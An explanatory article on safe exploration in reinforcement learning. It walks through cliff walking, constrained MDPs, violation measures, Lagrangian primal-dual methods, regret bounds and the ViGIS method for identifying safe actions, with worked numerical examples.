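# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: when a learning agent can avoid every violation and when it cannot

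## Trial-and-error learning and the problem of harmful mistakes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Researchers have used it to play board games and to hover helicopters. The program learns that an action is bad by taking it and scoring poorly, so it has to make mistakes. A bad move in a board game does no harm outside the game, but a helicopter can crash the first time the program tries the wrong control. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping such harm within a stated limit both during and after learning.

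Westley and Rens (2025), in *A Two-Phase Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Finding the Safe Policy Space*, illustrate the difficulty with a self-driving car. A car that learns only from its scores has to crash to find out that crashing is bad, but one that always takes the safest action probably never leaves its parking space. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) addresses how an agent can explore without causing damage or injury and still learn to act almost as well as possible.

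### Agents, states and rewards

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward (a single number) and a new state. An episode is one complete run, such as one game or one trip through a maze. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state.

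A textbook example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Searching on a low battery only sometimes runs it flat, so the same action in the same state can end well or badly.

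This description of the robot is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made up of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. An agent that knew these probabilities and the rewards could compute a good policy before acting. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually does not know them, so it has to gather experience.

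The agent aims to maximise its total reward over time. Many methods give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

### Q-learning and random exploration

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of the simplest ways to learn a policy from experience. In its basic form the agent keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for every state $s$ and action $a$. The number estimates the total reward that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

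$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new state, and the maximum is the largest entry for that state. The bracket is the gap between what the agent has just found and what it expected. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of that gap closed by the update. Suppose every entry starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and an action brings a reward of −100. The entry for that action drops to −50, and every other entry stays at 0.

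An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry in the table, which researchers call the greedy choice, often settles on an action too early. In a standard test on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions each, a greedy agent found the best action in only about a third. In the rest, its first tries of the best action happened to go badly and it never tried it again.

The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent takes the greedy action, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one of all the available actions at random. The proof that Q-learning reaches the best policy also relies on continued exploration, because it assumes that the agent never stops updating any entry in the table. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to an agent that keeps trying every action in every state, including the disastrous ones.

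Random exploration selects actions regardless of danger. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) gives the example of helicopter hovering, where epsilon-greedy exploration may crash the helicopter constantly, especially when $\varepsilon$ is large.

### Gridworlds and the cliff

Much of the research on this problem uses gridworlds, environments in which the agent moves one cell at a time on a grid like a chess board. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a suite of them, uses such abstract environments because they make the learning problem very simple and leave few other factors that could confuse the result. The paper also treats them as a minimal check, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a small grid is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated setting.

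Small grids are also useful for studying safe exploration because researchers can list every state and count every violation. A violation occurs when the agent enters a state or takes an action that a safety constraint forbids. Researchers still use gridworlds. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) tested their algorithm on a gridworld and a simulated driving task.

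Cliff walking is a standard textbook example of how exploration can cause harm. The grid has four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner (S) and has to reach the bottom right corner (G). The ten cells between them are a cliff (C).

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
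```

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it always moves in the direction it chooses. Every step brings a reward of −1, so shorter routes score better. Stepping into the cliff brings −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The best route goes up one cell, then right along the edge of the cliff, then down to the goal, and takes 13 steps.

The textbook compares Q-learning on this grid with a close relative called SARSA. SARSA's update differs in one term:

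$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

In this formula $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, whether greedy or random. SARSA is named after the sequence its update uses: state, action, reward, state, action. It estimates how good a state is given how the agent really behaves, including its random moves, whereas Q-learning estimates how good the state would be if the agent always acted well from there.

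With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, Q-learning learns the short route along the cliff edge and occasionally falls off. SARSA learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning collects less reward per episode than SARSA during training, although the route in Q-learning's table is better.

The arithmetic is short. At each step the agent makes a random choice with probability 0.1, and one of the four possible moves is down, so each step beside the cliff carries a chance of 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5%, of a random step over it. The edge route passes ten such cells. The chance of getting past all ten is $0.975^{10}$, about 78%, which leaves about a 22% chance of a fall. (The start cell also touches the cliff, on its right. Counting it raises the figure to about 24%.)

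With a 22% chance of losing 100 points, the agent loses 22 points on average, not counting the steps it has to repeat. The detour along the top row takes 17 steps, only four more than the edge route. SARSA's estimates include the falls, so the detour scores higher. Q-learning's estimates leave them out, because an agent that always acted well would never fall. Q-learning is right that the edge route itself is safe, since the harm comes from the random moves the agent makes while following it.

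SARSA's caution is limited too, because its update includes the cliff only as a large negative reward to be weighed against extra steps, not as something forbidden. If the penalty were small enough, the detour would no longer be worth taking.

### A safe final policy and safe learning

In cliff walking, an agent can learn a safe policy without behaving safely while it learns. Once Q-learning has finished and the random moves are switched off, the agent walks along the edge every time without falling. During training, however, more than a fifth of its attempts to cross end in the cliff for as long as $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.1.

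One response is to lower $\varepsilon$ gradually towards zero. Both algorithms then settle on the edge route and the falls die out. The early falls remain, though, because a table entry changes only when the agent takes that action in that state. Eleven entries lead into the cliff, one for each of the ten cells above it and one for the start cell, and each fall corrects only one of them. If the table starts at zero, the other ten are still 0 after the first fall, which is higher than the slightly negative entries of moves the agent has already tried. So even the greedy choice sends the agent over the edge from one cell after another. SARSA learns in the same way, and it arrives at its cautious route only after it has fallen.

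Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, define safe exploration by the second demand, that every intermediate policy be safe as well as the final one. They note that this demand can be dropped while the agent trains in an accurate simulator, where crashes damage nothing real. It still applies when no such simulator exists, which they say is common in robotics and autonomous driving, and when an agent trained in simulation continues learning in the real world. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) likewise holds that an agent in a physical system cannot risk a catastrophic action, even while it lacks complete knowledge of its environment.

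Many methods called safe reinforcement learning do not aim to avoid every violation. According to *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026), most of them penalise unsafe states or limit how often the agent enters them, but the agent still enters some during training. Some methods train a safety critic, a separate estimator of danger that needs examples of unsafe events to learn from.

A mathematical guarantee can have the same gap. Lin and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges, which describes where learning ends up. During training, the agent knows which states are safe but not, in advance, which actions will keep it in them, and the algorithm takes an exploration rate $\varepsilon$ as an input, much as ordinary Q-learning does. The convergence proof doesn't establish how many violations occur during training, so they have to be counted separately.

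### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

The 2015 survey by García and Fernández was the first widely used overview of safe reinforcement learning. Their definition covers safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify by respecting them in either phase. They sorted the existing methods into two families.

Methods in the first family change the objective. The agent might seek the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, instead of the one with the highest average reward. García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example by Matthias Heger with two policies. Ignoring a small term that both share, one policy earns 311 on average but can earn as little as 44, while the other always earns 310. An agent seeking the highest average would choose the first policy to gain 1 point, even though its worst outcome is 266 points lower. Other methods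 in this family subtract a measure of risk from the reward, such as the variance of the return or the probability of reaching an error state. Others set a limit that the policy must respect, as constrained MDPs do.

Methods in the second family keep the objective unchanged and alter how the agent explores. Most use outside knowledge. Designers can fill in the table, or its equivalent, before learning starts, derive a first policy from recorded demonstrations, or let a teacher give advice during training. A smaller group uses a measure of risk to decide which actions the agent tries. The winning entry in the helicopter task at a 2009 reinforcement learning competition used outside knowledge. It started from neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies, and its designers allowed only slight changes to them. The competition scored performance after the learning phase, so a safe start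 helped only if it improved that later performance.

García and Fernández noted that the families overlap, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently. The division still matters for the first mistakes. A penalty for falling has no effect on an agent that has never fallen and has no other information about the cliff. Initial knowledge can help from the first step, but García and Fernández warned that it is not enough by itself, because the agent can later explore states that this knowledge does not cover.

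Ten years later Westley and Rens kept this division and added methods that use a model of the environment to anticipate violations. Their own method first works out which actions are safe and then learns the task. They tried it on small problems, including a taxi world and a bank robber game.

An agent can learn a task without a single violation only if three conditions hold. First, from the starting state there must be some way of acting that carries no chance of a violation, now or later. Second, the agent must know enough about the environment before its first action. Yang and colleagues consider safe exploration almost impossible when the environment is completely unknown. Third, the agent's estimates from experience must be accurate enough that it never mistakes a dangerous action for a safe one.

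## What counts as a violation and how violations are measured

In cliff walking, a violation is a fall, and a researcher can count the falls. Violations are harder to define when some harms are worse than others. A warehouse robot does more harm by knocking over a shelf than by scraping it, so its owner might accept a few scrapes a day but no fallen shelves. To turn that into a limit, the designer has to put a number on each kind of harm and decide whether a harmless day can make up for a bad one, and these choices can affect whether the same robot violates the limit.

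### Constrained MDPs and expected cost

The usual starting point is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. It is an ordinary MDP in which each step brings a cost as well as a reward. The cost is zero when nothing harmful happens, and the designer sets a budget for the total cost of an episode. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the budget:

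$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

Here $c$ is the cost, $d$ is the budget, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes that policy $\pi$ could produce. A model can have several costs, each with its own budget.

This constraint lets a single episode go over the budget as long as others stay far enough under it. Suppose a robot can deliver parcels by a short aisle at a cost of 2 or by a long aisle at a cost of 0, and the budget is 1. If the short aisle earns more, the best policy is to choose each aisle with probability 1/2 on every trip. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta note in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to be random in this way. An ordinary MDP of the same kind always has a best policy that is deterministic.

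The budget also links decisions that are separate in an ordinary MDP, where the best way to continue from a state depends only on that state (Bellman's principle of optimality). According to *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), a limit on expected frequencies can produce a problem whose only optimal policy breaks this principle, while limits on each run avoid the difficulty. Expected-cost problems are still manageable when the transition probabilities are known. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studied how to solve them by linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear limits. It applies because the expected reward and cost are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state.

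### Limits on individual episodes and steps

The warehouse robot could follow either of two policies. Policy A scrapes a shelf once in every episode, at a cost of 1. Policy B does no harm in nine episodes out of ten and knocks a shelf over in the tenth, at a cost of 10. Both average a cost of 1 per episode, so both satisfy a budget of 1. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to the expected-cost constraint because it treats rare severe harm as equal to frequent mild harm, which can lead to riskier behaviour.

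A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any violation at all. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \delta$$

With $\delta$ at 0.1, up to one episode in ten may contain a violation of any severity. Whether a policy meets this limit depends on what the designer counts as a violation. If any contact with a shelf counts, policy B passes and policy A fails. If only a fallen shelf counts, policy A has no violations, while policy B's probability of a violation is still 0.1.

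An expected-cost limit can enforce a chance constraint, but it may be stricter than necessary. If each unsafe step costs 1, the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below 0.1 also keeps the probability below 0.1. But a robot that enters a forbidden zone in one episode out of a hundred, and stays there for 50 steps, averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode. It breaks the expected-cost limit even though its chance of a violation is only 0.01. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress this difference because robot designers often want to bound the probability of a collision.

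Averaging over the steps of an episode has the opposite problem, because it can hide how many episodes contain a violation. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the chance constraint with the average probability of being safe at each step, and notes that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for safety. A robot that makes one unsafe move in every 100-step episode is safe at 99% of steps but commits a violation in every episode.

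Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the harm into account by averaging over the worst episodes. For an episode with total cost $Z$, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, define it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Z-\nu)^+\right]\right\}$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is the average cost of the worst $1-\alpha$ share of episodes. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, that is the worst tenth, which averages 1 for policy A and 10 for policy B. A limit of 5 would accept A and reject B. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, though, the worst fifth of B's episodes mixes disasters with harmless runs and averages exactly 5, so B would pass. (Some papers use the name for a simpler quantity. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties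 on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, apply it to the expected amount by which an episode exceeds its budget. With a budget of 1, that is 0 for A and 0.9 for B.)

A step-wise constraint looks at every step separately. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give each state $s$ a cost $c(s)$, set a threshold $\tau$, and add up the excesses over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps:

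$$C(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(c(s_h^k)-\tau\right)^+$$

A step below the threshold leaves this total unchanged, so a safe step cannot offset an unsafe one. If each scrape or fallen shelf happens within a single step and the threshold is 1, policy A's total stays at 0, while policy B's grows by an average of 9 every ten episodes. With a threshold of 0, both totals grow by an average of 10 every ten episodes.

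The strictest constraint allows no chance of a violation. Xiong and colleagues call a policy feasible if

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\left(s_h \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for some } h\right) = 0$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of unsafe states. This rules out a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation just as firmly as one with an even chance.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per episode | 1 | 1 |
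| Probability of any contact | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a fallen shelf | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 1 | 10 |
| Step-wise excess over 1, per ten episodes | 0 | 9 |
| Feasible, if only a fallen shelf is a violation | yes | no |
| Feasible, if any contact is a violation | no | no |

A designer can also require that the total for an episode never exceed the budget. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn this requirement into a limit on each step. The agent tracks the remaining budget, and no step may use more than what is left. With a budget of 1, policy A uses the whole budget in every episode, and policy B exceeds it whenever it knocks over a shelf.

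Constraints that must be satisfied with certainty usually reduce reward, according to the survey. Most of the survey's expected-cost algorithms that learn by acting guarantee safety only after learning has finished, if at all, while most of those that require every step to be safe with certainty also guarantee it during training, under their own assumptions.

### Penalties and multipliers

The simplest way to make an agent take safety into account is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but the penalty is hard to choose. Suppose the warehouse robot has three options. The short aisle earns 10 and leads to an average of 0.2 collisions per trip, the long aisle earns 6 and leads to 0.04, and staying in the charging bay earns nothing and causes no collisions. The last three columns show each option's average score under different penalties per collision.

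| Option | Reward | Collisions per trip | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | 10 | 0.2 | **8** | −10 | −30 |
| Long aisle | 6 | 0.04 | 5.6 | **2** | −2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With a collision penalty of 10, the robot takes the short aisle because the extra reward exceeds the penalties for its collisions. With a penalty of 200, the expected penalty outweighs the reward even on the careful route, so the robot never moves. Any penalty between 25 and 150 makes the robot take the careful route, but the designer needs the collision rates to find that range and usually doesn't know them before training.

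Even a well-chosen penalty cannot single out some trade-offs. Suppose the owner allows 0.12 collisions per trip. The best policy then uses each aisle half the time and earns 8. But a robot with a penalty below 25 always takes the short aisle, and one with a penalty between 25 and 150 always takes the long one. At exactly 25 the two aisles tie, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer an even split. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints instead of fixed penalties in deep learning, objects more broadly that varying a penalty can recover every best trade-off if the problem is convex, but deep learning rarely meets this geometrical condition.

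The Lagrange multiplier method replaces the fixed penalty with one that the algorithm adjusts during learning. The designer sets the budget $d$, and the algorithm works with

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}] - d\right)$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ acts as the penalty. The algorithm alternates between two updates. It changes the policy to raise $L$, and then it changes the multiplier according to how far the policy's expected cost is from the budget:

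$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}] - d\right)\right\}$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. Methods of this kind are called primal-dual methods. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls when it is under. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) calls the multiplier a "penalty knob" and warns that large values can destabilise learning.

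The method can fail to settle. In the warehouse example, suppose the budget is 0.12, the step size is 50, the multiplier starts at 20, and the robot always switches to the option with the best score. At 20 the robot takes the short aisle and exceeds the budget by 0.08, so the multiplier rises by 4 to 24. That is still below 25, so the robot takes the short aisle again and the multiplier rises to 28. Now the long aisle scores better. Its collision rate is 0.08 under the budget, so the multiplier drops back to 24. From then on the robot alternates between the two aisles. Its average collision rate over each pair of trips is exactly 0.12, although every second policy exceeds the budget.

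Real algorithms change their policies more gradually, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a well-known problem even for methods with a single multiplier. Computing the exact best multiplier for the current policy does not remove the instability. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this multiplier jumps from zero to its largest permitted value as soon as the expected cost exceeds the budget. The paper adds a quadratic term to make the response continuous.

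Jiang and colleagues add the cost so far to the agent's state and penalise only episodes that exceed the budget, whereas an ordinary multiplier penalises cost in every episode, even those within the budget. In their example, two routes each have a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, a third has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3, and the budget is 4. The agent prefers the third route with a multiplier of only 1.1 under their method, compared with 2.6 under the ordinary method, which also penalises that route.

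### Cancellation between episodes

A learning algorithm can meet its budget on average while repeatedly exceeding it. Suppose a robot with a budget of 1 alternates between two policies with expected costs of 0 and 2. For each pair of policies, the excesses over the budget are −1 and +1, which sum to zero. If only positive excesses count, the sum is 1.

Efroni and colleagues called this effect "error cancellations". They analysed algorithms that learn in a constrained MDP without knowing its costs or transition probabilities. They could bound the sum of the positive excesses for algorithms based on linear programming, but only the signed sum for those based on multipliers, and they left open whether the latter could have a stronger guarantee. This gap mattered because many practical algorithms use multipliers, which take less computation.

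Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. If $J_k$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$, the two sums are

$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(J_k-d\right) \qquad\qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(J_k-d\right)^+$$

Researchers call these totals regret. An algorithm that alternates between too risky and very cautious policies can have zero weak regret even though it is unsafe in every second episode. Its strong regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

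To damp the swings, Müller and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness in the policy and a quadratic term in the multiplier. In the warehouse, the bonus would make the robot shift gradually from one aisle to the other as the multiplier passes 25, so it could settle on a mixture. They prove that, with high probability, their algorithm's strong regret grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. Since this is slower than $K$, the average positive excess per episode shrinks towards zero.

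They also compared the algorithm with the standard version on a small, randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. They made the reward and the safety constraint conflict so that the algorithms had to trade one off against the other. The standard version kept swinging between violating the constraint and satisfying it, and changing its learning rate altered the speed of the swings but not their size. The ranking depended on the measure, with the standard version doing better on weak regret and the new algorithm on strong regret.

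If the strong regret is at most $K^{0.93}$, then at most $K^{0.93}/\varepsilon$ episodes can use a policy that exceeds the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more. That is a shrinking share of $K$, but it shrinks slowly. Ignoring constant factors, about 380,000 of a million episodes could use policies that exceed the budget by at least 1. Later in 2024, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, by Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, lowered the bound to about $\sqrt{K}$, which reduces the figure to about 1,000. Their multiplier is a large number when an optimistic estimate of the cost exceeds the budget, and zero otherwise.

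An algorithm that starts without knowing the costs or transition probabilities cannot guarantee safety in every episode without further assumptions because, as Müller and colleagues observe, an agent cannot know an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once. Xiong and colleagues prove a lower bound on step-wise violations in a similar setting. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent starts with a policy that stays strictly within the budget and knows that policy's cost. With this prior knowledge, their algorithm keeps every policy it uses within the budget, with high probability.

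Even this "zero violation" refers to expected cost. Strong regret has the same limitation because each $J_k$ is an average over everything that could happen in the episode. It stops a low-cost policy from offsetting a high-cost one, but a single policy's lucky episodes still offset its unlucky ones. With a budget of 1, an agent that always used policy B would have zero strong regret and still knock over a shelf about once every ten episodes.

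### When an average is enough

Averages have a large practical advantage because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward. For a fixed multiplier, the penalised problem is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that existing algorithms can work on. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) introduced the Safety Gym tasks in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. Averages are also convenient for reporting results, and Westley and Rens use an averaged violation measure in their taxi world.

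For some kinds of harm, an average is also the right measure. If a robot wears down its tyres or uses too much electricity, the owner cares about the total, so a day of low use offsets a day of high use. Requiring a zero probability of violation for such costs would reduce reward for little benefit.

The argument fails when the harm is severe or final. Stradi and colleagues give the example of a car, which cannot compensate for earlier crashes by being overly safe later. If the crash destroys the car, there may be no later episodes to include in the average. A small probability of harm per episode doesn't solve this either, because it accumulates. A robot with a 1% chance of destroying itself in each episode has about a 63% chance of doing so within 100 episodes.

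Ease of computation is becoming a weaker reason to limit expected cost instead of the probability of a violation. The probability of a collision is the expected value of a number that is 1 if an episode contains a collision and 0 if it doesn't. Mestres and colleagues use this fact to add chance constraints, which limit such probabilities, to a policy-learning method built for expected costs. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and the drone flew between waypoints without colliding. Their theory gives a high-probability bound on how far the policies can exceed the limit during training, although they acknowledge that the practical version of the method doesn't meet all of the theory's assumptions.

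An expected-cost budget of zero accepts exactly the policies that have zero probability of a violation, because costs are never negative. But the guarantees of Müller, Stradi and Li all assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero. In the method of Stradi and colleagues, the larger multiplier is inversely proportional to the margin between that cost and the budget, so it grows without limit as the margin shrinks to zero. An agent that must avoid every violation therefore needs a different kind of method, one that works out which actions could lead to a violation.

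## Finding the safe actions first: taxi world, bank robber and cart-pole

Westley and Rens built such a method, Violation-Guided Identification of Safety (ViGIS), which has two phases. The first phase identifies which actions are safe in each state, without regard to the task. The second is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent chooses only among those actions. The safe policy space is the set of policies that use only actions judged safe.

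In cliff walking, the first phase would block the eleven moves that lead into the cliff. The agent could then walk along the edge with $\varepsilon$ still at 0.1 and never fall, because it would also choose its random moves from the allowed actions.

ViGIS has two variants, which differ only in the first phase. ViGIS-P uses known transition probabilities to calculate which actions are safe, while ViGIS-L learns this by trial and error. In both, the designer must specify in advance which states violate each constraint. Westley and Rens consider ViGIS most similar to methods that look ahead with a model, such as the shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), which adjust a policy according to each action's probability of being safe.

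### The violation measure

Both variants score actions with a violation measure from a 2023 master's thesis by Nana. The designer gives each constraint a tolerance, which is the probability of violation that an action may carry without penalty. In an example from Westley and Rens, a taxi-routing system would rather send a taxi through a storm than through a high-crime area, so storms have a tolerance of 0.5 and crime has a tolerance of 0.1. The measure for action $a$ in state $s$ is

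$$V_C(s,a) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(c_i,p_i)\in C}\max\left\{0,\;\hat{P}(c_i\mid s,a)-p_i\right\}$$

Here $C$ is the set of constraints, $|C|$ is the number of constraints, $\hat{P}(c_i\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action violates constraint $c_i$, and $p_i$ is the tolerance for that constraint. Suppose a move has a 0.3 chance of taking the taxi into a high-crime area and a 0.4 chance of taking it into a storm. The crime risk exceeds its tolerance by 0.2 and the storm risk is within its tolerance, so the move scores the average of 0.2 and 0, which is 0.1.

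ViGIS allows an action if its score is no higher than a threshold $\beta$. If $\beta$ and all the tolerances are 0, ViGIS-P allows only actions that have no chance of a violation at the next step.

Like a step-wise constraint, the measure applies to each step separately. But it averages over the constraints, which can hide a large risk. Westley and Rens don't discuss this effect, but it follows from their formula. Suppose there are four constraints with zero tolerance, and a move has a 0.8 chance of hitting one hazard and no chance of hitting the others. Its score is 0.8 divided by 4, or 0.2, so a threshold of 0.2 allows it. The same move scores higher when there are fewer constraints:

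| Number of constraints | Score of the move | Blocked at 0.2? | Blocked at 0.5? | Blocked at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.4 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | 0.27 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 0.2 | no | no | no |

Adding a hazard at the far end of the map can therefore make a nearby cliff acceptable. With four constraints, even a move that is certain to hit one hazard scores only 0.25. Using the largest excess instead of the average would remove this problem. So would a threshold of 0, because an average of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0.

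### ViGIS-P: calculating the safe actions

ViGIS-P finds the probability of violating a constraint by adding up the probabilities of all the next states that violate it:

$$\hat{P}(c\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\delta(c,s')$$

where $\delta(c,s')$ is 1 if state $s'$ violates constraint $c$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a taxi tries to move right on a slippery grid. It has a 0.8 chance of going right, a 0.1 chance of slipping up and a 0.1 chance of slipping down. If there is a cliff to the right and a high-crime area below, the move has a 0.8 chance of violating the cliff constraint and a 0.1 chance of violating the crime constraint. With only those two constraints and zero tolerance, its score is 0.45.

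ViGIS-P does this for every action in every state before the agent moves, so the first phase causes no violations. However, the calculation covers only the next step, so a move into a harmless cell scores 0 even if every way out of that cell is dangerous.

The calculation also takes more computation as the environment grows. For each state and action, the algorithm treats every state as a possible next state and checks every constraint, so the number of calculations is proportional to $|S|^2|A||C|$, where $|S|$, $|A|$ and $|C|$ are the numbers of states, actions and constraints. In Westley and Rens's example, a 20-by-20 maze with four actions and two constraints needs about 1.28 million calculations. Their timings also grew with the square of the number of states.

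In a gridworld, much of this work is unnecessary because a slippery move can lead to at most three cells, and the other cells add 0 to the sum. If the algorithm checked only the possible next states, the same maze would need at most 9,600 calculations.

The number of states is harder to reduce. In a game with a moving guard, each state must include both the agent's and the guard's positions. If it also includes whether the agent has picked up the money, a map with 100 open squares has up to 20,000 states. A continuous problem has infinitely many states, so ViGIS-P cannot list them.

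### ViGIS-L: learning the safe actions

ViGIS-L doesn't need the transition probabilities. The agent tries actions and records the violations that follow. When it arrives in state $s'$, it first scores that state:

$$W(s')=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(c_i,p_i)\in C}\max\left\{0,\;\delta(c_i,s')-p_i\right\}$$

It then updates its estimate for the action it took:

$$\hat{V}_C(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\hat{V}_C(s,a)+\alpha\left[W(s')+\eta\min_{a'}\hat{V}_C(s',a')\right]$$

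This has the same form as the Q-learning update, but it uses violations in place of rewards and a minimum in place of the maximum, because a lower score is better. The discount factor $\eta$ gives later violations less weight. Suppose there are four constraints with zero tolerance, the learning rate is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0. If the agent moves into a high-crime cell and violates no other constraint, $W(s')$ is 0.25 and the estimate for that move rises to 0.125.

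The last term lets ViGIS-L detect danger more than one step ahead. If every action in a cell has a positive estimate, a move into that cell gets one too, even if the cell itself is harmless. These estimates add up violations over time and can exceed 1, so they are no longer probabilities. Westley and Rens rescaled them in the gridworlds but not in the cart-pole task.

The two variants also treat tolerances differently, although Westley and Rens don't mention it. If a move has probability $P$ of violating a single constraint with tolerance $p$ at the next step, ViGIS-P gives the move a score of $\max(0,P-p)$. ViGIS-L gives a score of $1-p$ each time a violation occurs and 0 otherwise, so its immediate scores average $P(1-p)$.

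| Chance of violation | Tolerance | ViGIS-P score | Average immediate score in ViGIS-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With a tolerance of 0.5 and a threshold of 0, ViGIS-P allows a move with a 0.4 chance of a violation, but ViGIS-L blocks it after the first violation. In ViGIS-L, the tolerance reduces the weight of each violation without making any level of risk acceptable. The two scores agree in general only when the tolerance is 0, the value Westley and Rens used in both gridworlds.

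ViGIS-L can also miss a danger it hasn't yet experienced. If a move has a 10% chance of causing a violation, the agent has about a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 tries and about a 1% chance of seeing none in 44. If the table starts at 0, the move looks safe until the agent sees a violation. After that, harmless tries reduce the estimate but never bring it back to exactly 0, so a threshold of 0 continues to block the move.

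In the first phase, the agent starts each trial in a random state and stops after a fixed number of actions, so that it covers the environment evenly. It receives no task rewards. Because it has to commit violations to learn about them, Westley and Rens intend this phase to take place in simulation, before the agent moves to a physical robot.

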